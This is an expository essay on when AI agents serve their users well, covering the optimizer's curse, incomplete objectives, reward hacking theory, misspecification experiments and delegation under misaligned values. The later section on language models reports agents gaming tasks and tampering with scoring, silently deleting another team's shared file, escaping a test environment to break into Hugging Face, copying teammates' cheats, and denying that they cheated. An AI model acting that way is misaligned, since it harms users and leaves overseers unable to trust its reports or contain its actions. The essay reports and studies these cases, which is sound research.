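Here the user is still better off with an agent that chooses among 1,000 options than with one that chooses among 10, and in each row she gets about 71 per cent of what a perfect agent would have found. But the shortfall more than doubles, so an agent with more options has to know more about her to keep the shortfall from growing. To bring it back down to 0.45 with 1,000 options, the agent would have to cut the standard deviation of its errors from 1 to about 0.59. If its evidence about her consists of independent observations of equal quality, that takes nearly three times as many observations.

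The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. An error that raises every score by the same amount doesn't affect the choice, because the ranking stays the same. The calculation also assumes that the agent judges every option equally well, which becomes less plausible as its action set expands to cover new parts of the user's life. Suppose the agent knows the user's taste in hotels well, so that its errors there have a standard deviation of 0.5. If it chooses among ten hotels, the one it books will be worth 1.38 on average. Suppose it then also considers 100 houseboats and farm stays, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest score will almost always belong to one of these, since their scores vary most, and the option it books will be worth about 1.12 on average, which is less than the user got when the agent considered only hotels.

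*The Optimizer's Curse* recommends combining each estimate with a prior by Bayes' rule before choosing. In this example, the agent should multiply its hotel scores by 0.8 and its houseboat scores by 0.2. A hotel that scores 1.5 is then worth 1.2, which beats the 0.8 for a houseboat that scores 4. With the correction, the extra options raise her average to about 1.5. When all the errors are the same size, the correction lowers every score in the same way and does not change the choice.

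Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected, with some justification, that this only moves the difficulty to the prior, since somebody has to decide how much the true values vary and how large the errors are. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which also estimates the spread of the true values from the data. That helps an agent that has seen its user judge many hotels, but it doesn't help much with houseboats if she has never stayed on one.

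### When a few errors are very large

Errors about a person's wishes may be enormous more often than a normal distribution would predict, because an agent can misunderstand what kind of thing it is looking at. A listing in the centre of Lisbon at €9 a night with 4.9 stars could be a parking space. An agent that scores listings on price, location and rating will rank it above every hotel in the city.

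Suppose the agent's errors are normal, as in the table, for 99 options in 100. It misreads the remaining one completely and gives it a random score between 10 and 20, unrelated to the option's value. With 10 options, the chance of at least one misreading is just under 10 per cent, and the agent's choice is worth 0.98 on average. With 100 options, the chance is 63 per cent and the average falls to 0.65. With 1,000 options, a misreading is practically certain, and since the agent always picks a misread option, the average is zero, the same as if it booked at random.

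The same thing can happen whenever the errors have a heavier tail than the true values, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme values. A very high score is then more likely to come from a large error than from an excellent option. As the agent searches more options, the top score rises and error makes up a growing share of it. If excellent options are at least as common as huge errors, the user can still gain from a longer search.

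An agent that took its misreadings of the user into account could ignore any score above 10 and recover nearly all of what it had lost. But it would need a fairly good idea of how it misjudges the user, which is harder to get than a list of what she likes.

### Searching for a match with an imperfect copy

So far each option has had one error. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) studies a search in which the agent knows both the user and every candidate imperfectly, across many attributes. An AI clone is software trained on a person's data to imitate them. Suppose the traveller moves to Lisbon and wants a flatmate. She could meet a few people, or she could move in with the person whose clone suits hers best after her clone has talked to thousands of others.

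Liang represents a personality as a point in k-dimensional space, with one dimension for each attribute, such as punctuality or style of humour. The user is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, and the candidates are spread evenly through it. She wants somebody similar, so her payoff falls as the distance between her and her match grows. When she meets people in person, she sees these distances exactly. On the platform, each clone is the person's true point plus a normally distributed error with variance σ² in every attribute, and the platform picks the candidate whose clone is closest to hers.

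With one attribute, the closest of m people she meets is at an average distance of 1/(m + 1), which shrinks towards zero as m grows. The platform can't reduce the distance to zero by searching more clones, because errors in the clones mean that even a candidate whose clone matches hers perfectly may be some distance from her in reality. If σ is 0.05, 17 meetings beat a search over any number of clones. Liang proves that some number of meetings beats such a search for any number of attributes, and that two meetings suffice when there are enough attributes.

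The reason is geometric. The share of candidates within distance r of the user is rᵏ, where k is the number of attributes. With one attribute, half of the candidates are within 0.5. With ten, about one in a thousand are, and with 150, fewer than one in 10⁴⁴, so almost every candidate is nearly as far away as possible. Liang simulated the two kinds of search with σ² = 0.05, and these are some of the average distances.

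| Attributes | Better of two people met | Best of 10,000 clones | One person at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.055 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.868 | 0.366 | 0.909 |
| 50 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.980 |
| 150 | 0.9902 | 0.9903 | 0.9934 |
| 1,000 | 0.9985 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 |

The clones do far better with ten attributes, and still clearly better with 50. From about 150 attributes, meeting two people does better, but the lead is too small to distinguish from chance in 1,000 trials, and both methods find somebody barely closer than a stranger. The result is therefore weak evidence for meeting two people, and better evidence that a huge search adds very little once the errors are much larger than the differences between candidates.

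How quickly they do so depends on an assumption about the errors. Liang keeps the error in each attribute constant as attributes are added, while the ball stays the same size, so the candidates differ less in any single attribute. At 150 attributes, the combined error of two clones has about 15 times the variance of the true differences. If the error per attribute also shrank, so that the two clones' total error stayed well inside the ball, an unlimited search would continue to beat two meetings however many attributes there were. Liang also notes that, with the number of attributes fixed, the distance to the best match on an unlimited platform falls to zero as the clones become exact, whereas the benefit of enlarging the pool is capped.

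The conclusion also fails if only a few attributes matter, or if a few core attributes predict the rest. Liang cites attempts to predict romantic compatibility from a broad range of traits, which suggest that people can't easily be reduced to a few attributes. That seems right for flatmates and spouses but is less obvious for hotels, although Liang extends the model to buying a home, where a family conveys its ideal imperfectly and the system judges each house imperfectly. The proofs assume evenly spread candidates and normally distributed errors, but Liang expects the mechanism to hold under other distributions. Liang leaves for later work the cases where users weight some attributes more than others, or where nothing else counts if an attribute falls below a threshold.

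The agent could combine the two methods by drawing up a shortlist for the user to meet. Liang conjectures that with very many attributes this is hardly better than meeting the same number of strangers, because the shortlist is close to a random draw. The figures above suggest that a shortlist would help a great deal with ten attributes.

Liang also considers candidates who differ only in how much data the platform has on them. The user's match is then more likely to come from the group with more data, and the probability approaches 1 as the number of attributes grows. In the houseboat example, by contrast, the agent favoured the options it knew least about. The results differ because an error can raise a houseboat's score without limit but can't bring a candidate closer than a perfect match, and when there are many attributes, errors mostly push two clones apart. So a designer can't tell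 whether poor knowledge will make an option look better or worse without checking what the agent is maximising.

### What it costs to reach agreement by talking

The user could try to fix the agent's errors by talking to it until they agree. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) analyzes how much communication that takes. In its model, N parties, who may be people or AI systems, must agree on M tasks. Each task has an objective that gives every possible state of the world a number between 0 and 1. The parties start with different information and different priors, and exchange messages. They agree when, for every task, their expected values for the objective differ by at most ε, except with some small probability δ.

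Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, any method of communication needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

For one user and one agent, N is 2, so the number of objectives matters most. In this case, an agent that has to agree with the user about price, comfort, privacy and her standing at work needs at least four times as many bits as one that has to agree about price alone. Greater precision has a smaller effect, since the logarithm only doubles when the tolerance falls from a tenth to a hundredth.

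This bound doesn't mention the number of states, D, which is where the counting problem would appear. A stricter bound does. It applies when each bit of a message changes the likelihoods by no more than a fixed factor, and when the parties first construct a shared prior and then use it to reach agreement. The initial information must also link all the states in a single chain with no spare connections. For some objectives and priors, the bits required then grow at least in proportion to

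M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)),

where D is the number of states in the smallest task and ν measures how far apart the priors are at the start. If hotels have ten features with four levels each, D is about a million. The product D × ν shows why the agent's prior matters so much. If the agent begins with the user's own prior, ν is zero and the term disappears. Nayebi's upper bound has a similar form: once the parties share a prior, the number of further messages they need doesn't depend on D at all. An agent that starts out with roughly the right picture of her can skip most of the conversation.

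Both lower bounds describe worst cases. Some combinations of objectives and priors require this much communication, but a particular user's may require much less, for instance if her values are additive. A method of communication outside the restricted class might also avoid the dependence on D. On the other hand, Nayebi assumes that the parties are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, exchange messages without noise and don't try to mislead each other, and real conversations have none of these advantages.

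Agreement is also a slightly odd target for an assistant. An agent may agree with its user because the user has persuaded it of something false. The two usually need to agree only about what to do, not about every expected value. Nayebi notes that the framework covers agreement about actions, since an objective can record which action is best.

Nayebi analyses methods for parties with limited computing power, in which each party estimates the other's expectations by random sampling. If their priors differ by ν, such a method in some cases needs at least on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. Finding a disagreement about something that happens once in a million dinners may therefore take about a million samples. Adding hotels and kinds of errand adds more of these rare states, some of them dangerous. Nayebi advises giving up on uniform coverage and concentrating on the parts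 of the state space where mistakes would be most serious. For the agent in Lisbon, this probably means settling allergies and large payments before asking which side of the plane she prefers.

### Predicting what an action will lead to

Functional alignment also depends on the agent knowing how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide range of long tasks must have learned such probabilities.

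They call an approximation of these probabilities a world model: for each state and action, it gives the chance of every possible next state. Their agent receives a goal made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. It counts as competent if, for every goal of this kind, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Anyone who can watch how it acts on different goals can then work out each transition probability P to within

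√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, it can complete an errand either by getting a hotel to confirm by email or by reaching a clerk by phone. Its choice shows which it treats as more likely to work, and the probabilities can be estimated from enough such choices. Suppose an event happens half the time and an agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best one. If the agent can handle 11 sub-goals, its choices reveal the event's probability to within 0.24, and if it can handle 101, to within 0.07. Longer tasks therefore require a more accurate picture of the world, even if the agent's success rate stays the same.

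For an event that happens one time in a hundred, the same agent with 101 sub-goals has a permitted error of about 0.015, which is larger than the event's probability. The agent could therefore be highly competent by this standard and still treat a rare event, such as shrimp in the sauce at the grill, as impossible.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities never change and the agent sees everything. It also assumes that goals have more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities, so an agent that picks a flight in one step may need no world model. The theorem also requires the agent to be competent at every goal, but this seems less essential. In an experiment with 20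 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, yet the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The assumption that the agent sees everything matters most for a personal assistant, because a user's beliefs and moods are hidden. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be as flexible as one that sees everything. The user also changes over time, while the model assumes fixed probabilities. Moving to new surroundings, such as the fishing town where grills cook prawns, can require more knowledge than taking on new goals in familiar surroundings. An agent can pursue any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous features causes the other, but it may need to know this to adapt when the environment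 changes.

The theorem is about the environment, and it applies to the user only where the agent has to predict her. The goals come from outside the agent, so the proof doesn't require it to know whether they are good for her. If one sub-goal is to get her approval for a payment, a competent agent will have to learn when she approves payments. It may find that she agrees to almost anything after eleven at night, which would help it book the hotel but not predict whether she will like it.

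## What happens when the agent's objective omits something the user cares about

An agent may ask its user to approve payments after eleven at night even if it has no false beliefs about her, because its objective counts approvals and gives no weight to whether she would have agreed in the morning. Gathering more evidence about her reduces the estimation errors behind the optimizer's curse, but it does not add weight to a concern that the objective omits.

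Leaving something out of an agent's objective harms the user when the omitted thing competes with what the objective includes. Suppose an agent chooses hotels by price alone, and the user also cares about quiet. If cheap hotels are as quiet as expensive ones, she gets a very good price and an average amount of quiet, and a longer search still helps her. But if the cheapest hotels are cheap because they are above nightclubs, the search for a lower price makes her lose sleep.

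*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose objective omits some of what its user values. The user values L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. The agent's objective also rises with these attributes, but it depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so only some combinations of values are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent changes the world until its objective is as high as possible.

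If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher.

### Sixteen free hours

Suppose the traveller has 16 free hours a week, and her agent can fill them with paid freelance work. She spends the remaining hours with friends. With w hours of work and r hours with friends, her utility is

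U = log₂ w + log₂ r,

so doubling either one adds a point. The agent's objective is simply w.

| Hours of work (agent's score) | Hours with friends | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5.58 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 12 | 4 | 5.58 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.91 |
| 15.75 | 0.25 | 1.98 |
| 15.94 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

If the user starts with four hours of work, the first four hours the agent adds make her better off. After that her utility falls, slowly at first. It can fall without limit, because eventually each halving of her time with friends lowers it by nearly a full point and adds only minutes of work.

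Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with any incomplete objective under two conditions. The first is that, for every level of utility u, the possible states worth at least u to the user form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worth less than u. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound.

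The example shows how the proof works. Among the weeks whose utility to her is at least 3, the one with the most work has about 15.48 hours of it. Any week with more work is worth less than 3, but the agent can still raise its score by taking a few more minutes from her friends. The same argument works for every other level of utility, so an agent that keeps optimising, by any method, eventually pushes her utility below all of them.

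The first condition usually holds when returns diminish, meaning each extra hour of something is worth less than the one before. If the user valued every hour of work and every hour with friends equally, her utility, w + r, would be 16 however the agent divided the week. When the condition fails, at least one incomplete objective avoids the guaranteed loss, but others may still do great damage.

The second condition depends on which actions the agent can take. If her friends insist on six hours a week and the agent can't cancel on them, it stops at ten hours of work and she ends up at 5.91, better off than when she started. If they insist on only one hour, she ends up at 3.91. A flight picker can hardly affect her friendships, so its objective can safely leave them out, but an agent that accepts work and declines invitations in her name can reduce them to almost nothing.

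### Changing the assumptions

Each of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies drops an assumption of their model. One prevents the agent from changing any attribute its objective omits. If the objective also values the remaining attributes as the user does, every gain in the agent's score is an equal gain for her. In the example, the agent could sell only hours that she wasn't already spending with friends. But the agent has to know what to leave alone, and that presumably includes many things it was never told about.

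Another remedy is for the user to review the agent's work at regular intervals, when she can give it a new objective or switch it off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because an agent might ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain between two reviews. In the worst case, her best choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it takes from an omitted attribute only what it needs to improve the included ones.

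The user then includes in the objective the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility she gains per unit of resources spent. Close to the current state, any improvement in the agent's score then makes her better off. With four hours of work and twelve with friends, an extra hour of work is worth three times as much to her as an extra hour with friends, so an objective that counts only work is right for now. At eight hours each, an extra hour of either is worth the same, and she should stop the agent. If the agent moves one hour from friends to work every week and she checks weekly, she can stop it at the best point, after four weeks. If she first checks after eleven weeks, she has one hour left for her friends.

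With both remedies, the user can reach the best possible state. At each review, the objective includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others constant. The agent never needs to know her whole utility function, only which trade is worth making next. But she has to notice for herself when something she never mentioned is running short, and the agent has to work slowly enough for her to notice in time.

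### When a better score can never mean a worse result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns an agent that optimises to the end. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study whether raising one objective can ever lower another at all. They compare policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. Two objectives are "hackable" relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

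J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two objectives. If there is no such pair, the objectives are unhackable, and an agent that improves its score under one can't make things worse under the other.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. An objective that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe because, although it misses some improvements, it never ranks a worse result above a better one. An objective that counts only the attic is unsafe because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Coarse weights can also make an objective unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, an objective that counts each as 1 is safe. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same objective wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

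Now suppose the robot has enough battery to clean only one room. The objective that counts only the attic becomes safe, since all three rooms are worth the same. The objective and the owner's values haven't changed, but the robot has fewer policies to choose from.

Allowing mixtures of policies makes safety much rarer. Suppose the traveller values a dinner with her colleague at 10, a concert at 6 and a trade reception at 0, while her agent's objective assigns them 10, 2 and 0. Both rank the evenings in the same order, so an agent that must choose one kind of evening for the whole week will choose the one she prefers. But if it can alternate between dinners and receptions, the average evening is worth 5 to her, which is less than a concert. Under the agent's objective, the average is also 5 but a concert is worth only 2, so the agent prefers alternating to a week of concerts.

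Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning it contains some policy together with every slight variation on it. On such a set, two objectives are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them is indifferent between all the policies. An objective that omits anything affecting the user's ranking can therefore lead the agent to a policy that is worse for the user. Restricting the agent to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies with almost no randomness, doesn't help, because both sets still contain open sets.

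The answer is different when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any objective there is then another that ranks the policies differently but is still safe to optimise. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which fails if the policies all lie on a single line. For example, if an agent can only choose how often to take the early flight instead of the late one, any objective must rank taking it more often as better, worse or equally good. Two objectives that rank the policies differently are then exact opposites, unless one of them ranks all the policies equally. The theorem also shows only that some safe alternative exists, so a designer who leaves out friendships because they are hard to measure has no assurance that the resulting objective is safe.

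*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired objective isn't hackable when only two policies are compared: a reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired objective. The guarantee is modest, but it may be the one a user wants when deciding whether to replace an agent she already trusts.

An agent's errors about the world can do the same damage as omissions from its objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers an agent with the right objective but a wrong model of what its actions cause. On large sets of policies, an agent using such a model essentially always ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. For finite sets, the conditions that make a safe objective possible don't guarantee a safe world model.

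Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's objective as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although no robot is likely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. It also treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster. Hackable objectives don't always get hacked, so a designer can't use the theorem to predict how often an agent will find the bad policies.

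### Experiments with more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this experimentally in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase a numerical reward, to train small neural networks in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards and compared each agent's score on the faulty reward with its score on a "true" reward not used in training. They also varied how capable the agents were.

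| What Pan and colleagues increased | Simulation | Faulty reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Several | Rose | Fell, sometimes abruptly |
| Training time | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | About the same | Fell |
| Quality of observations | COVID | About the same | Fell slightly |

Pan and colleagues mainly tested the effect of model size, which they varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. Larger models did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the decline came with a sudden change in behaviour, which they call a phase transition.

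The clearest example comes from the traffic simulation, where the true reward included short commutes but the agent's reward used the cars' average speed instead. Small models merged onto a motorway by making the other vehicles slow down slightly. Past a certain size, models learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway could drive faster, but it left the passengers on the slip road stuck there. A designer who had watched only the smaller models would have had little warning of this behavior.

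The COVID reward covered public health and the economy but omitted political backlash against restrictions. Larger models imposed restrictions earlier, before there was much sign of infection in hospitals, and so kept both illness and average restrictions low. This policy scored very well on the reward, but a real government might have faced unrest. In the insulin simulation, the reward measured medical risk but not expense. Larger models lowered the risk by giving more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $0.32 a unit and $1,350 for an emergency visit, about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one visit, and the larger models' treatment was more expensive overall. The agent couldn't observe who was paying, which determines whether the extra expense harms the patient.

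As models grew, performance on the true reward declined in only one of the four cases where the agent's reward included the right concerns but gave them the wrong weights. It declined in four of the five cases where the agent's reward replaced a concern, left one out or measured it in only part of the simulation. Nine cases that the researchers designed themselves can't establish a rate, but the difference is what one would expect if even a low weight restrains an agent in a way that omission doesn't. Low weights still aren't safe, since in Riverraid an agent whose reward gave too little weight to smooth flying did worse on the true reward after long training, although increasing model size had no such effect.

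Most of the faulty rewards were positively correlated with the true ones, even when the agents exploited them. So an objective that has tracked the user's satisfaction so far may still be unsafe. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, but on at least one task, each detector did about as well as guessing or worse.

### Goals that users misstate

The designers of these experiments deliberately left things out of the agent's objective, but Mechergui and Sreedharan argue in *Goal Alignment* that ordinary users do this without noticing, because they misunderstand the agent or can't foresee how it will act on an instruction.

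Mechergui and Sreedharan use goals, which are lists of facts that should be true at the end, instead of numerical rewards. A stated goal is misaligned if the agent has some plan that achieves it without achieving everything the user wanted. In their example, a user who wants good tea asks a household robot for tea, and the robot uses the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard because they are nearest. She either forgot to mention quality or didn't realise that anyone would use the bad leaves.

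The robot has to ask about particular facts, such as whether she would mind tea without water. If it only asked whether she wanted anything else, she would never think to say that tea should contain water, because she can't imagine making it any other way. Similarly, the traveller is unlikely to tell her agent that a hotel room should have a window, but she could answer at once if the agent asked. However, there are far too many such questions for an agent to ask them all.

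Mechergui and Sreedharan narrow down the user's possible goals by having her describe a plan. She tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it and take the good leaves from the top shelf. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. But if the robot knows what she believes about it, it can work out that she expects to end up with good tea, made with a ladder. Her real goal must be some or all of that result. If the robot can achieve all of it another way, it doesn't need to ask her anything. Otherwise, it starts with the questions that would narrow down her goal the most, such as whether the ladder matters.

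Mechergui and Sreedharan tested their program on 25 standard planning problems, each with one fact deleted from the stated goal. In 13, the program found a satisfactory plan without asking anything, although between 13 and 69 facts were in doubt. In the hardest of the larger problems it asked about 29 facts out of 55 on average, and in small problems about stacking blocks it asked about nearly all of them. No people took part, and the program had an exact description of the user's beliefs about it, which no real assistant has. Mechergui and Sreedharan showed that such knowledge would save many questions, but not how an agent could get it.

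*Expectation Alignment* (2024) extends the approach to numerical rewards and describes a worse case in which the user is so wrong about how the agent works that no reward function both produces the outcome she wants and looks correct to her. More careful instructions wouldn't help, because she would reject the ones that work.

### Whether language models fill the gaps

Pan's agents had no information about people beyond what was in their rewards. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so a user hardly needs to tell it that tea contains water or that a chief executive who wants higher profits doesn't want a rival's bank account hacked. A defender of current assistants can say that they account for most unstated concerns by default. They also rarely push an objective to its limit. Asked to find some freelance work, an assistant will probably find enough to fill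 a few hours and report back, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent never stops optimizing.

If this is right, agents should seldom follow the literal wording of a task in a way that defeats its purpose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often they do. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

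Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file and finished without reporting it, though an office worker would have known without being told not to delete a file that another team was still using.

The best models' results support the defender. But a model trained on human writing can evidently still cheat in more than half of its runs, so knowing what people expect isn't enough. Whether the agent acts on that knowledge seems to depend on the rest of its training. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for taking shortcuts to a result. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July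 2026 a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a security test escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

How often agents cheat also depends on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six leading models in which agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33 per cent cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Asking an agent whether it cheated is no substitute for checking. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five of the leading models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested cheated on hacking tasks, and most would not admit it.

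These tests mostly involve technical work with a definite pass mark, which a user's errands seldom have. Complaints from users are closer to everyday use but are much weaker evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, mainly from sites popular with programmers. An AI classifier labelled 43 per cent of the reports as overeagerness, 17 per cent as destructive actions and only 6 per cent as reward hacking, and rated about 3 per cent of all reports as severe. Nobody knows how many tasks went without incident, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong. They do suggest that agents annoy users more often by doing too much than by gaming a measure.

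None of these figures directly measures how many of a user's unstated concerns an agent takes into account. The defender's case is strongest for concerns that nearly everybody shares, because those appear throughout the training data, and much weaker for concerns particular to one person. A language model can guess that the user wants a bed and a window and would like to see her friends sometimes, but it can't know from general reading that one of them is moving abroad next month and that she would turn down almost any amount of work this month to see him.

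## Trusting an agent with one kind of decision or with every kind

An agent that would fill the traveller's last free evenings with her friend may still be very good at booking flights. People often delegate to someone who knows more than they do, even when that person's priorities differ from theirs. They pay a financial adviser fees they would rather not pay, and they follow doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a user should delegate to an AI system whose values may not match hers.

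Their answer depends on three factors. Accuracy is how good the agent's beliefs about the world are. Value alignment is how closely its objective matches the user's utility function. Reach is the set of acts available to it, which also determines what problems it meets. The user is unsure about all three and has to rely on her own probabilities. Universal delegation means she would hand the agent any decision. Context-specific delegation is limited to decisions of a particular kind and demands much less of the agent.

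### Shared values, different beliefs

Suppose first that the agent has exactly the user's utility function and differs from her only in its beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues start from a theorem in *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021). In the theorem, a person "values" an expert if, for every possible decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's opinions settle it as by picking any option herself. Dorst and colleagues compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The person has to commit to deferring before she hears what the expert thinks.

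She "totally trusts" the expert if, for every uncertain quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X | A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t,

where A(X) is the expert's estimate of X and E is her own expectation. In words, if she learned that the expert expects X to be at least t, she would expect at least t as well. Dorst and colleagues prove that she values the expert if and only if she totally trusts it.

Without total trust, a user can't count on good results from delegating every decision. Suppose the agent rates an unfamiliar hotel at either 80 or 60, and the user thinks that hotels it rates at 80 are worth 70 to her on average. If the agent has to choose between that hotel and her usual one, which is certainly worth 75, it will pick the unfamiliar hotel whenever its rating is 80, and she will lose five points on average. Overrating a single quantity in this way is enough to rule out universal delegation. The other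 half of the theorem, that total trust guarantees good results in every decision, is harder to prove.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two states of the world. Suppose there is a rail strike on Saturday in one and not in the other, and the user thinks each equally likely. If there is a strike, the agent is 80 per cent confident that there is, and if there isn't, it is 90 per cent confident that there isn't. One option, such as booking a taxi now, is worth 1 to the user in a strike and −1 otherwise, and the other is worth the reverse, so she expects 0 from either. In a strike, the agent expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from the taxi and −0.6 from the alternative, so it books the taxi. If there is no strike, it expects −0.8 from the taxi and 0.8 from the alternative, so it chooses the alternative. Delegating is worth 1 to her because the agent chooses correctly in both states. She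 also totally trusts it, because its beliefs are closer to the truth than hers in both states.

If the agent's opinions are reversed, so that it is 80 per cent confident of whichever state is false, it makes the wrong choice every time and delegating is worth −1. Dorst and colleagues use a similar example to argue against a popular rule for deferring to experts, which is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning what its own opinions are. The user can follow that rule here, because an agent that learned its own opinions could work out which state it was in. But the agent's current opinions are still useless for making decisions.

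The user can have total trust in the agent without copying its probabilities. If she learned that the agent was 80 per cent confident of a strike, she would be certain there was one, because she knows the agent has that opinion only when there is a strike. She can be more confident than the agent because it is unsure of its own opinions and gives a 20 per cent chance to the state in which it would hold different ones. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert modest. If the agent is certain of its own opinions, she can trust it with every decision only if she would adopt its probabilities exactly on learning them.

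### When values may differ too

Herrmann and colleagues then let the agent have its own utility function, v, while the user has u. She doesn't know v or the agent's beliefs, but she has probabilities for the various combinations. Let k stand for one such combination, a full description of what the agent believes and values. They prove that she can value the agent in every decision only if, for every k she thinks possible and every pair of acts a and b,

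if E[u(a) | k] > E[u(b) | k], then A[v(a)] > A[v(b)].

The left side gives her expectations after she learns k, and the right side gives the agent's. So if she would prefer a to b after learning what drives the agent, the agent must also prefer a to b. The converse also holds, so the condition is exactly what universal delegation requires. The condition also applies to beliefs. If the agent thinks one event is more likely than another, she must think the first is at least as likely as the second after learning k.

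The proof relies mainly on a condition called richness, which requires that for any two acts and any event, there is a third act that amounts to doing the first if the event happens and the second if it doesn't. Suppose there is one k for which the user would prefer a and the agent prefers b. By richness, there are two acts that have identical results unless k is true, in which case one amounts to a and the other to b. The agent picks the one that amounts to b. This is worse for the user if k is true and no better for her otherwise. So any disagreement, however unlikely or specialised, makes some decision unsafe to delegate.

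The theorem also has some smaller conditions. The agent must be certain of its own beliefs and values, so the theorem doesn't cover the modest agent in the strike example. If the agent is indifferent between two acts, she must think it might pick either. Finally, there must be an act that is certain to produce one outcome and another act that is certain to produce an outcome she prefers.

### A bet on rain

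Disagreement does less harm when the agent has only one kind of decision to make. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a user who will be offered a bet on rain. She wins 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it stays dry, and she doesn't yet know x. She thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. The agent shares her values and will put the chance at either 60 or 40 per cent. She considers the agent badly underconfident, because she is sure that it will rain if the agent says 60 and stay dry if the agent says 40.

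The agent accepts the bet whenever its probability of rain is higher than x. The user's expected winnings are as follows.

| x | She decides alone | The agent decides | She hears the forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

For any x, she does at least as well by delegating, and she does better when x is between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet she would often disagree with the agent. For example, if x is 0.9 and the agent says 60 per cent, she would want to accept a bet she is sure to win, but the agent would turn it down.

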